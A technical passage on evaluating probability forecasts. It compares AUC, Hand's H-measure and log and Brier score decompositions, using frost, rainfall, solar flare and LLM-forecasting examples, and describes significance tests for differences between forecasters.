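The concave hull is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the ROC curve. We draw it by bridging each dent with a straight line. In the five-case record, the line runs from a hit rate of 2/3 and no false alarms to a hit rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1/2, which raises the area from 0.833 to 0.917. Giving cases 3 and 4 the same forecast would have the same effect. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, a standard method of recalibration, merges neighbouring groups of cases wherever the event frequency falls as the forecast rises. It then assigns each merged group its overall event frequency, which is 50% for cases 3 and 4. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that this doesn't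 contradict the invariance of the AUC, because merging two forecasts is not a strictly increasing transformation.

A practical argument for the hull is that a user can reach any point on one of its straight lines by choosing at random between the thresholds at the line's two ends. However serious misses are relative to false alarms, at least one of those two thresholds is better than any threshold inside the dent. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend the hull for comparing discrimination, and they quote medical researchers who called using dented curves "irrational".

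But we can only draw the hull after seeing the outcomes, and it never lowers the AUC, so it makes forecasters with short records look better than they are. Gneiting and colleagues found that, for 5,449 rainfall forecasts for the West Sahel, the hull raised the AUC of some methods by about 0.01 and left others unchanged to two decimal places. *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) gives a twelve-case example in which the hull raises the AUC from 0.75 to 0.84. When the record is long, a dent in the curve may also reflect a real fault in the forecaster's ranking, which the hull would hide.

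### Hand's objection

The previous section described proper scores as weighted averages of the losses that councils with different thresholds would suffer if they relied on a forecaster to decide when to salt the roads. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) shows that the AUC is also a weighted average of these losses, but with weights that depend on the forecaster. Hand considers this a fundamental flaw.

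For a calibrated forecaster, the result is simple. Imagine one council for each case in the record, with a threshold equal to the forecast in that case. If all of them follow the forecaster, then

average loss = 2b(1 − b)(1 − AUC)

A higher AUC therefore means a lower average loss, but the forecaster's own forecasts determine which councils are in the average.

Suppose there is frost on half of all nights. Ada says 20% on half of the nights and 80% on the other half. Ben says 10% on a quarter of the nights, 50% on half of them and 90% on the remaining quarter. Both are calibrated, and both have an AUC of 0.80. The table gives the average loss per night for councils with five different thresholds, and the weight of each council in the two AUCs:

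| Council's threshold | Loss with Ada | Loss with Ben | Weight in Ada's AUC | Weight in Ben's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.075 | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.075 | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 25% |

Ada and Ben have equal AUCs because each has an average loss of 0.10 under their own weights. If we used one forecaster's weights for both, the other would win, with an average loss of 0.075 against 0.10.

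Hand compares this to deciding who is taller by comparing one person's height in inches with another's in centimetres. How bad a missed frost is compared with wasted salt depends on the roads and the price of salt, so it should be the same for every forecaster.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, weights thresholds the same way for every forecaster. By default, the weight of threshold t is 6t(1 − t), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The log score's weights, 1/(t(1 − t)), are lowest at 50% and rise toward 0% and 100%. Hand then rescales the average loss so that a useless forecaster gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Ada's H-measure is 0.41 and Ben's is 0.34, because Ada is the better guide for councils with thresholds near 50%.

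The AUC and the H-measure can rank predictors differently on real data. Hand used two sets of facts about a bank's customers to predict which would be good borrowers. The AUC was higher for one set (0.591 against 0.567), but the H-measure was higher for the other (0.038 against 0.035).

The H-measure also has drawbacks. Hand admits that his default weights are arbitrary, and he and Anagnostopoulos later proposed different ones in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012). The measure also depends on the base rate. Because Hand assumes that every user finds the best threshold for her costs, he calculates it from the concave hull of the ROC curve, which can overstate how good the forecasts are. One of his artificial examples has an AUC of 0.5 but an H-measure of 0.35, higher than those of two others with AUCs of 0.75.

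### Other ways to choose a threshold

Flach and colleagues reply that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They consider this too optimistic, since many users don't know how to find it, and the best threshold on past data may not be the best on new data. Suppose instead that a user picks a case at random and takes its forecast as her threshold, whatever her costs are. In a large record, she can expect to misclassify this share of cases:

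2b(1 − b)(1 − AUC) + (b² + (1 − b)²)/2

The formula is the same for every forecaster, and if all cost ratios are equally likely, her expected loss is proportional to this share. The AUC is therefore a coherent measure of loss. But the rule is a strange one, because at a base rate of 50%, someone who used it with a perfect ranking would still misclassify a quarter of the cases.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) offers a more sensible rule, in which users set quotas. If a miss accounts for 30% of the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm, the user predicts the event for the 30% of cases with the highest forecasts. If all cost ratios are equally likely, the user's expected loss again falls linearly as the AUC rises.

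Of two models compared on the same data, one has the better AUC, 0.79 against 0.67, but the worse Brier score, 0.33 against 0.24. For users who take the forecasts at face value as probabilities, the model with the better Brier score causes smaller losses, 0.231 against 0.328. For users who set quotas, the model with the better AUC causes smaller losses, 0.188 against 0.248, and its loss is the lowest of the four even though it is badly calibrated.

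But quotas based only on costs can go badly wrong when events are rare. Suppose there is frost on one night in 100, and a council has a threshold of 5%. A miss then accounts for 95% of the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm, so the council would salt the roads on 95 nights out of 100. Over those 100 nights, it would waste about 4.7 units on salt, while never salting would cost 0.95.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the AUC is coherent when an outside constraint fixes the share of cases to select, such as how many patients a hospital has room to examine or how many transactions a bank has the staff to investigate. It then makes sense for the threshold to differ between forecasters. If every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the expected hit rate is b/2 + (1 − b) × AUC, which is 0.633 for the five-case record.

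Critics also object that the AUC covers every possible cutoff, though hardly any users would consider them all. A fraud team that can check 1% of transactions will never check 90% of them, and it needs to know how good the ranking is at the very top. Some researchers use only part of the area under the curve for this reason.

The reply therefore justifies the AUC for people who select cases by rank and have little idea how many they will select. Hand's objection still applies to decisions like the council's, because the council can salt on as many nights as it likes and should decide each night by comparing the chance of frost with its own threshold. Neither side disputes the simpler meaning of the AUC as the share of pairs in the right order. That meaning involves no costs or thresholds and is the same for every forecaster.

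## Splitting the log score into calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

The AUC depends only on discrimination. A log score also depends on calibration and on how uncertain the outcomes were, so a poor one doesn't tell us what went wrong. To find out, we can split the average of any proper score into three parts:

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration measures how much the forecaster lost because her probabilities didn't match the observed frequencies. Discrimination measures how much she gained by telling cases apart. Uncertainty is the score she would have received by forecasting the base rate for every case.

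### Murphy's version for the Brier score

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score in this way. His method suits forecasters who use only a few round numbers. For each case, let f be the share of events among all the cases that got the same forecast p. Then

miscalibration = average of (p − f)²

discrimination = average of (f − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

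Meteorologists call the first term "reliability", although a high value is bad, and the second "resolution". Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, gives an example with 64 cases, 30 of them events:

| Forecast | Cases | Events | Share of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The Brier score is 0.199, which is 0.012 − 0.061 + 0.249. This forecaster has little to gain from better calibration. Her main weakness is that she gave 50% to 20 of the cases, and those forecasts give almost no information about which cases would be events.

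Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, found an easier way to get the same numbers. First recalibrate the forecasts by replacing each p with its f. Then

miscalibration = original score − recalibrated score

discrimination = base-rate forecast's score − recalibrated score

uncertainty = base-rate forecast's score

When we substitute these into the identity, everything cancels except the original score. This holds for any score, so the same method works for the log score.

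### Why bins cause trouble

Many statistical models produce forecasts like 0.3172 that never occur twice. The five-case record has the same problem. Each forecast value appears only once, so every f is 0 or 1 and the recalibrated forecasts are perfect. Murphy's formulas therefore treat the whole Brier score of 0.192 as miscalibration and give the highest possible discrimination, 0.240. Five different forecasts chosen at random would get the same discrimination, and their whole Brier score would also count as miscalibration.

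The usual remedy is to sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10% to 20%, and to use the average forecast and the share of events in each bin. But the results depend on the bins:

| Bins for the five-case record | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, split at 1/2 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.240 | 0.272 |
| Three, split at 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.240 | 0.224 |
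| One for each forecast | 0.192 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

With two or three bins, the three usual terms don't add up to the true Brier score, because the formulas treat every forecast in a bin as if it were the bin's average. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe's *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* shows that two more terms are needed to account for the variation inside bins. In its example of 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal, the three usual terms added up to as much as 25% more than the true Brier score when there were only a few bins.

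Siegert's differences always add up but still depend on the bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted observed frequencies against 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and the plots with 9, 10 and 11 bins looked drastically different.

### Isotonic recalibration

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the data to choose the groups. They recalibrate by isotonic regression, which finds the probabilities that best fit the outcomes without giving a case with a higher forecast a lower recalibrated probability. They calculate these probabilities with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which also turns a ROC curve into its concave hull.

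The outcomes in the five-case record, sorted from lowest forecast to highest, are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The only fall is from case 4 to case 3, so the algorithm merges those two cases and gives both the value 0.5, as it did for the ROC curve. The values are now 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. They never fall, so the algorithm stops. If the merger had created a new fall, the algorithm would have merged again.

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Recalibrated forecast | Original log penalty | Recalibrated log penalty |
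|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1054 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2040 | 0.6931 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9163 | 0.6931 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.3567 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1054 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 0.538 | 0.277 |

The base-rate forecast scores 0.673. Miscalibration is therefore 0.538 − 0.277 = 0.260 and discrimination is 0.673 − 0.277 = 0.396, with small differences due to rounding. The three terms add up to the original log score:

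0.260 − 0.396 + 0.673 = 0.538

With 0.11 in case 4, which makes the log score 0.738, discrimination would still be 0.396, and miscalibration would rise to 0.461.

With this method, neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. The algorithm's output scores at least as well under every proper scoring rule as any other reassignment of probabilities that never reverses the order of two cases. Leaving the forecasts unchanged is one such reassignment, and giving every case the base rate is another, so the recalibrated forecasts can't score worse than either.

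Under the Brier score, the results match Murphy's whenever the share of events never falls as the forecast rises. In Kolassa's example it falls once, from 25% to 19%, so the algorithm merges the two lowest groups. Merging them changes miscalibration and discrimination by only about 0.0003.

At Niamey, the rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the base-rate forecast's 0.244. The forecasts did contain some information about rain. Their discrimination was 0.044, the second highest of the four methods that Dimitriadis and colleagues compared. But the probabilities were badly off, and the resulting miscalibration of 0.066 was larger than the discrimination. For example, the recalibration algorithm changed every forecast between 40% and 81% to 48%.

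### Small samples flatter discrimination

A discrimination of 0.396 overstates the five-case forecaster's skill. The recalibrated forecasts give three cases a probability of 0 or 1 and are correct each time, but only because we chose those forecasts after seeing the outcomes. They don't show that an event is certain the next time she gives it a probability of 0.9.

Some of the 0.396 may be luck. Three events and two non-events can come in ten orders. If the forecaster had ranked the cases at random, each order would be equally likely, and her discrimination would average 0.21. Two of the ten orders give 0.396 or more.

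The miscalibration estimate is too high by the same amount, because we subtract the same recalibrated score to get both terms. The errors cancel in the total. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that an assessment based only on sample estimates of these two terms will be misleading, because it overstates what recalibration could achieve.

One remedy is to learn the recalibration from other cases, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) recommend in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, but the terms can then be negative. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) proposes fitting a straight line instead of an isotonic curve, because a line is less likely to fit noise. However, a line can't correct every kind of miscalibration.

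### The three terms in a large population

With enough cases, luck stops mattering, and each part of the log score has a name in information theory. Let c be the share of events among all cases with the forecast p. The average log penalty on those cases is H(c) + D(c, p), by the same algebra that showed why honesty pays. If the forecaster had given them the base rate instead, it would have been H(c) + D(c, b). Over the whole population, the base-rate forecast scores H(b), so the average of H(c) must be H(b) minus the average of D(c, b). Therefore

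log score = average of D(c, p) − average of D(c, b) + H(b)

The miscalibration term, the average of D(c, p), is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of the forecasts from the true frequencies. The discrimination term, the average of D(c, b), is the mutual information between forecast and outcome. It measures how much the forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome, on average, for someone who knows how to interpret it. The uncertainty term is the entropy of the base rate. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper score splits this way, with its own versions of divergence and entropy.

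This example adapts one from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado to rain. Suppose half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 10% chance. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the mutual information between her forecasts and the weather is zero. For a forecaster who gives each day's actual chance, the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368.

The isotonic discrimination term approaches the mutual information as the record grows, provided that c never falls as p rises. That condition fails for a forecaster who says 10% before every event and 90% before every non-event. Her forecasts have the highest possible mutual information, because a listener could reverse them. But isotonic regression can't reverse them, so it gives her a discrimination of zero.

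Only the uncertainty term, H(b), depends on the sample alone. It is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, but it changes with the base rate. Mutual information depends on both the forecaster and the questions, and it cannot exceed H(b).

### The solar flare contest

Dimitriadis and colleagues used the isotonic method to compare the four solar flare forecasts mentioned earlier. The test covered 577 days, 30.3% of which had a flare. The uncertainty term is 0.614 for the log score and 0.211 for the Brier score.

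| Forecaster | Log score | Log miscalibration | Log discrimination | Brier score | Brier miscalibration | Brier discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 0.449 | 0.027 | 0.191 | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium (SIDC) | 0.515 | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Trinity College Dublin (MCSTAT) | 0.587 | 0.101 | 0.128 | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |
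| Korean Space Weather Agency (ASSA) | infinite | infinite | 0.085 | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |

NOAA beat the Belgian observatory mainly because it was better at telling flare days from quiet ones. The Belgian observatory discriminated about as well as Dublin but beat it because Dublin's probabilities were much too high. That error cancelled 0.101 of the 0.128 Dublin had gained from discrimination. Recalibration with perfect hindsight would have improved Dublin's log score from 0.587 to 0.486, better than the Belgian observatory's actual score.

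The Korean agency's log score and log miscalibration are both infinite because it was certain of an outcome that didn't happen. Its discrimination is finite because isotonic regression never gives a probability of zero to an outcome that occurred in the record. That discrimination is also the lowest of the four, and recalibration can't raise it.

The Korean agency does better than Dublin on the Brier score but worse on the log score. On the Brier score, its better calibration (0.007 against 0.034) outweighs its weaker discrimination (0.035 against 0.052). Dimitriadis and colleagues also compared the two at each decision threshold. Users with thresholds up to about 30% lost less with Dublin's forecasts, while those with thresholds above 50% lost less with the Korean agency's. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, but the log score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1, so the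 Korean agency's mistaken certainty put it last.

The two scores disagreed even more about stronger, rarer flares, which occurred on 3.5% of 431 days. Of 17 forecasts, the one with the best Brier score used only the probabilities 0 and 1 and had an infinite log score. Most of the 17 had a worse log score than the base-rate forecast.

Under the Brier score, the Korean agency was almost as good as NOAA on miscalibration alone, but it had less than half of NOAA's discrimination. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) found a similar problem with image classifiers, where some improvements in calibration came with a drastic decline in overall performance.

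### An alternative to the AUC

Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest using the discrimination term instead of the AUC. Like the AUC, it doesn't change under a strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts. But it weights decision thresholds the same way for every forecaster, so it avoids Hand's objection.

Ada and Ben, the two calibrated frost forecasters, have equal AUCs but differ in discrimination. Under the log score, Ada's discrimination is 0.193 and Ben's is 0.184. Under the Brier score, the figures are 0.09 and 0.08. Because both forecasters are calibrated, Ada's higher discrimination gives her the better log and Brier scores.

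The discrimination term also has the same units as the score. If we know a forecaster's miscalibration and discrimination, we can work out her score relative to the base-rate forecast and how much she could gain from recalibration. We can't combine an AUC of 0.80 with a miscalibration of 0.03 to get her relative score.

The AUC and the discrimination term often agree in practice. Dimitriadis and colleagues studied entries to a contest to predict whether children's main carers would take part in job training. They found that the AUC was only weakly related to the Brier score but strongly related to its discrimination term. The AUC and the discrimination term can still disagree, for example when two ROC curves cross.

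I find the case for the discrimination term convincing when the record is long and someone can recalibrate the forecasts. On short records, the AUC has an important advantage. A forecaster who ranks the five cases at random has an average AUC of exactly 0.5, the correct value for no skill, but her average discrimination is 0.21 instead of zero. The AUC loses this advantage if we take it from the concave hull, because the hull comes from the same recalibration. The AUC is also easier to explain and doesn't require choosing a score first. Dimitriadis and colleagues prefer the Brier version, partly because all its terms are finite. The log version's discrimination term is always finite too, so this is no reason to avoid it for measuring discrimination alone.

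## Why the two measures rank forecasters differently

On the same questions, one forecaster can have the better log score and another the better AUC for either of two reasons. The one with the better AUC may rank the cases well but give them poorly calibrated probabilities, or both may be calibrated but have different kinds of information.

### Good ranking, bad numbers

Suppose there is frost on half of all nights. Carl forecasts an 84% chance of frost on half of the nights and a 16% chance on the other half. Frost occurs on 84% of the first group and 16% of the second, so he is calibrated, and his log score is H(0.84), or 0.440. If we pair a random frosty night with a random frost-free one, the frosty night has the higher forecast 70.6% of the time, and the two forecasts tie 26.9% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.84.

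Now suppose Carl makes the same calls but states them with more or less confidence:

| Carl's two forecasts | AUC | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.84 | 0.576 | 0.192 |
| 84% and 16% | 0.84 | 0.440 | 0.134 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.84 | 0.522 | 0.147 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.84 | 0.745 | 0.157 |

The AUC doesn't change, because the nights stay in the same order. But once his confidence passes about 98.6%, his log score is worse than the 0.693 he would get by saying 50% every night. When he forecasts 99% and 1%, almost all of his log score comes from the 16% of nights when he is wrong, each of which scores 4.605. His Brier score with those forecasts is still much better than the constant forecast's 0.25.

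A weaker forecaster than the overconfident Carl says 70% or 30% and is right 70% of the time. Her AUC of 0.70 is worse than Carl's, but her log score of 0.611 is better than his. The disagreement disappears if someone reads Carl's 99% forecasts as 84% and his 1% forecasts as 16%.

Flores and colleagues found a milder case when they compared two models on breast cancer risk data: logistic regression, a standard statistical model, and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Logistic regression had the better AUC (0.601, or 0.606 when it also used breast density, against 0.574), but XGBoost had the slightly better log score (0.155 against 0.156). When they split the log score into its parts, XGBoost was much better calibrated and only slightly worse at discrimination. The 0.001 gap in log score could be luck, but XGBoost's large deficit in AUC clearly didn't carry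 over to the log score.

### Different kinds of knowledge

Dora forecasts the chance of frost for the same nights as Carl, and she is also calibrated. On 40% of nights, she knows what will happen and says 100% or 0%. On the other 60%, she has no idea and says 50%.

| | AUC | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl (84% or 16%) | 0.84 | 0.440 | 0.134 |
| Dora (100%, 50% or 0%) | 0.82 | 0.416 | 0.150 |

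Dora has the better log score, but Carl has the better AUC and Brier score. Recalibrating the forecasts would not remove this disagreement, because both forecasters are already calibrated.

Carl's ROC curve rises steeply from the bottom-left corner to a hit rate of 0.84 at a false alarm rate of 0.16, then rises slowly to the top-right corner. Dora's goes straight up the left edge to a hit rate of 0.4, because she is never wrong when she says 100%. The nights she knows nothing about produce a diagonal segment from there to a hit rate of 1 at a false alarm rate of 0.6, and the curve then follows the top edge. Dora's curve is higher than Carl's at false alarm rates below about 0.09 and above about 0.51, and lower in between.

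The same pattern appears in what each forecaster's errors would cost councils that decide every night whether to salt the roads. As before, wasted salt costs a council its threshold t, and a missed frost costs 1 − t.

| Council's threshold | Average loss with Carl | Average loss with Dora |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 20% | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| 50% | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 80% | 0.080 | 0.060 |
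| 95% | 0.025 | 0.015 |

Dora's forecasts are better for councils with thresholds below 27% or above 73%, and Carl's are better for those in between. For example, a council with a threshold of 5% salts unless the forecast chance of frost is below 5%. Carl's forecasts are never that low, so a council using them salts every night, while one using Dora's can skip salting on 20% of nights.

Dora does better than Carl at thresholds near 0 and 1, which the log score weights more heavily. Under the log score, she leads by 0.092 at those thresholds and he leads by 0.068 at the middle ones, so she wins by 0.024. Under the Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally, her lead at the outer thresholds is only 0.017 and his lead at the middle ones is 0.033, so Carl wins.

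### Why the curves cross equally often

Carl's and Dora's ROC curves cross twice, and so do their curves of loss by threshold, which statisticians call Murphy curves. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that the two kinds of curve cross equally often whenever both forecasters are calibrated. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) uses Murphy curves to check whether one forecaster is better than another for every user.

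To see why the theorem holds, let F(x) be the share of nights on which a forecaster says x or less. For a calibrated forecaster,

loss at threshold t = t(1 − b) − area under F between 0 and t

The first term is the same for every forecaster, so the gap between two forecasters' losses at t is the area between their F graphs to the left of t, counted as positive where one graph is higher and negative where the other is.

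The gap between the ROC curves comes from the same two F graphs. Suppose both forecasters predict no frost on the same share of nights, those with their own lowest forecasts, and frost on the rest. The difference in how many frosts they catch is the area between the F graphs below the height of that share. We therefore add up the same patches of area for both kinds of curve, from left to right for the loss curves and from bottom to top for the ROC curves. The two running totals agree at the end of each patch, and each only rises or only falls within a patch, so they change sign the same number of times.

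Carl's and Dora's graphs enclose four patches, with areas of 0.032, 0.102, 0.102 and 0.032. Dora has the advantage in the first and third, and Carl in the second and fourth. If we add these up in order, Dora is ahead by 0.032 after the first patch, behind by 0.070 after the second, and ahead by 0.032 after the third. These running totals are the differences in loss at thresholds of 16%, 50% and 84%, respectively. They are also the differences in frosts caught per night when both forecasters predict frost on 80%, 50% and 20% of nights.

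*Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) extends the theorem from yes-or-no events to forecasts of averages, using Lorenz curves, which economists plot to show inequality. If the Lorenz curves of two calibrated forecasters cross only once, one forecaster is still better under some families of scores.

### When disagreement is impossible

If both forecasters are calibrated and their ROC curves don't cross, their loss curves don't cross either. The forecaster with the higher ROC curve then has a smaller or equal loss at every threshold, so she has both the better AUC and the better log score. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when one forecaster is sharper than the other, in the strict sense that her forecasts are more spread out towards 0 and 1. Neither Carl nor Dora is sharper in this sense, because Carl's forecasts are further from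 50% on average but only Dora's reach 0 and 1.

A forecaster who knows everything her rival knows and something more will be sharper, provided that both report the right probability given what they know. Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate this with an event that depends on four independent pieces of information. Every measure ranks the forecasters who know one, two, three or all four pieces in the same order.

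So if the log score and AUC rank two calibrated forecasters differently, each must know something the other doesn't. The converse doesn't hold, because the two measures may still agree on the order of forecasters whose curves cross.

Real forecasters are never perfectly calibrated, and their ROC curves have dents that can make the curves cross more often. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) therefore compares the curves' concave hulls, since one hull can lie above another even when the original curves cross. When one does, the forecaster with the higher hull would score better on both measures if both forecasters were recalibrated on that record.

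### One language model, five rewards

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether the choice of proper score matters when a language model learns to forecast. They trained five copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each copy with a different strictly proper score. Each copy wrote eight answers to each question, each ending in a probability, and training increased the likelihood of the answers that scored above the average of the eight.

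An honest probability has the best expected reward under all five scores, so any differences between the copies must come from the limited training. Besides the log and Brier scores, the rewards were the spherical score, a score called Beta(2,8) that gives most weight to low thresholds, and one called Beta(8,8) that gives most weight to thresholds near 50%. On 965 new questions, 28.5% of which resolved "yes", the results were:

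| Reward | Log score | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.7511 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.7372 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.7366 |
| Untrained model | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.7248 |

The log-trained copy had the best log score, and the Brier-trained copy had the best AUC. Both causes seem to contribute, since the log-trained copy was better calibrated and the Brier-trained copy separated events from non-events better.

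But the evidence for a real disagreement is weak. Turtel and colleagues calculated margins of error only for the improvement in Brier score over the untrained model. The Brier-trained copy improved by 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.031, and the result for the log-trained copy was almost the same. These results show that training helped, but not which copy is better.

The table pools five answers to each question. When Turtel and colleagues used the median of the five instead, the Brier-trained copy led on both measures, with a log score of 0.503 against 0.505. It also led the log-trained copy on both measures when they used a single answer.

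They then repeated the training three times with each of these two rewards, using different random starting points. The average AUC was 0.7395 for both. The AUCs of the three Brier-trained copies ranged from 0.733 to 0.752, so the original lead of 0.010 was well within the variation between runs. The log-trained copies still had better log scores, averaging 0.513 against 0.524, and the worst of them was slightly better than the best Brier-trained copy. If the choice of reward made no difference, all three log-trained copies would rank ahead of all three Brier-trained copies by chance one time in 20.

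The advantage in log score may therefore be real, but the one in AUC probably isn't. The experiment also covers only one model and one set of news questions. Turtel and colleagues used the same training settings for every reward instead of tuning them for each one, and some copies of the model wrote about seven times as much text as others.

### Other recent comparisons

Other recent studies have also found that proper scores and AUC agree only partly. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) found a correlation of −0.50 between log score and AUC, where −1 would be perfect agreement because better forecasts have lower log scores and higher AUCs. The log and Brier scores agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.88, as we would expect since both depend on calibration and AUC doesn't.

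Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on prediction-market questions, then trained two methods to combine their answers. He used the Brier score instead of the log score. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, logistic regression had the better Brier score (0.241 against 0.264), but a small neural network had the better AUC (0.657 against 0.633). The 44 events and 50 non-events form 2,200 pairs, so the difference in AUC is about 53 pairs.

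Good models often score too closely for any measure to separate them. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 prediction models on 94 biomedical datasets, using AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, and found no statistically significant differences among the ten models with the best average ranks.

### Testing a difference question by question

We can test whether a gap in log score is more than luck by subtracting one forecaster's penalty from the other's on each question. The average of these differences is the gap in log score. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. If the gap is less than about twice its standard error, luck is a reasonable explanation.

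This paired test is usually much more sensitive than comparing two separate margins of error, because some questions surprise everyone and subtracting one forecaster's penalty from the other's removes the part they share. Suppose each forecaster's penalties have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the correlation between them is 0.9. Over 965 questions, the standard error of the gap is 0.009 with pairing and 0.027 without it. Even with pairing, a gap of 0.005, like the one between Turtel and colleagues' two leading copies, would be smaller than one standard error.

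AUC compares questions with one another and isn't an average over them, so it needs a different method, usually the bootstrap. We draw 965 questions at random from the original 965, allowing repeats and keeping both forecasters' answers to each question together, then calculate both AUCs and the difference between them. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives a margin of error. The same procedure works for the log score.

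Detecting a real disagreement between the two measures can take thousands of nights of forecasts, as it would with Carl and Dora. If the nights when Carl is right are unrelated to the nights when Dora is certain, her lead of 0.024 on log score would equal two standard errors only after about 3,400 nights, and his lead of 0.02 on AUC only after about 2,200. After 965 nights, there would still be a one-in-seven chance that Carl had the better log score.

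The tests can also disagree with each other, as they did when Douven compared his two trained methods with a simple average of the 15 models:

| | Reduction in Brier score | Questions on which it beat the average | Sign test | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 15.6% | 62 of 94 | p = 0.002 | p = 0.049 |
| Logistic regression | 23% | 46 of 94 | p = 0.837 | p = 0.002 |

The sign test counts the questions each side won, regardless of the size of each win. The permutation test repeatedly swaps the two penalties on randomly chosen questions and measures how often the average gap is as large as the real one. Logistic regression won fewer than half of the questions, but its wins were larger than its losses. The permutation test takes those sizes into account, so it is the right test for whether a forecaster has a better average score.

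All of these methods assume the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same war may all depend on one decision, and treating them as separate evidence makes the margin of error too small. Resampling whole groups of related questions is safer in such cases.

### Which ranking to follow

If the disagreement is real, the right choice depends on what people will do with the forecasts. Flores and colleagues sort uses by whether each case gets its own decision or all the cases compete for a fixed number of places, and by whether the evaluator knows the threshold or number of places in advance. Their recommendations are roughly:

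| | Separate decisions | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number known | Average loss at that threshold | Share of selected cases that are events |
| Threshold or number uncertain | Brier or log score | AUC |

The councils that salt roads make separate decisions with different probability thresholds, so a proper score suits them. A forecaster with a good AUC but badly wrong probabilities can mislead such users.

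Flores and colleagues argue that most real uses are like this and that researchers usually report the wrong measures. In the survey of conference papers described earlier, 56% of the relevant papers at the machine-learning conference ICML reported accuracy, as did 61% at the fairness and accountability conference FAccT. At the health conference CHIL, 79% used AUC. Accuracy is the right measure only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine.

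The survey is good evidence of which measures researchers report, because Flores and colleagues checked the language model's readings with a stronger model and spot-checked a handful of papers themselves. It is weaker evidence that researchers report the wrong measures. The stronger model classified the overwhelming majority of the papers as involving separate decisions, but Flores and colleagues left this result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning. A paper that introduces a general method may also not be meant for any particular decision.

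Even for separate decisions, the full log score can cover too wide a range of thresholds. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but guidelines put the risk threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over only that range. They clip every forecast to the range, calculate the log score, and subtract the score a perfect forecaster would get after the same clipping. They then divide by the width of the range on a log-odds scale to get the average.

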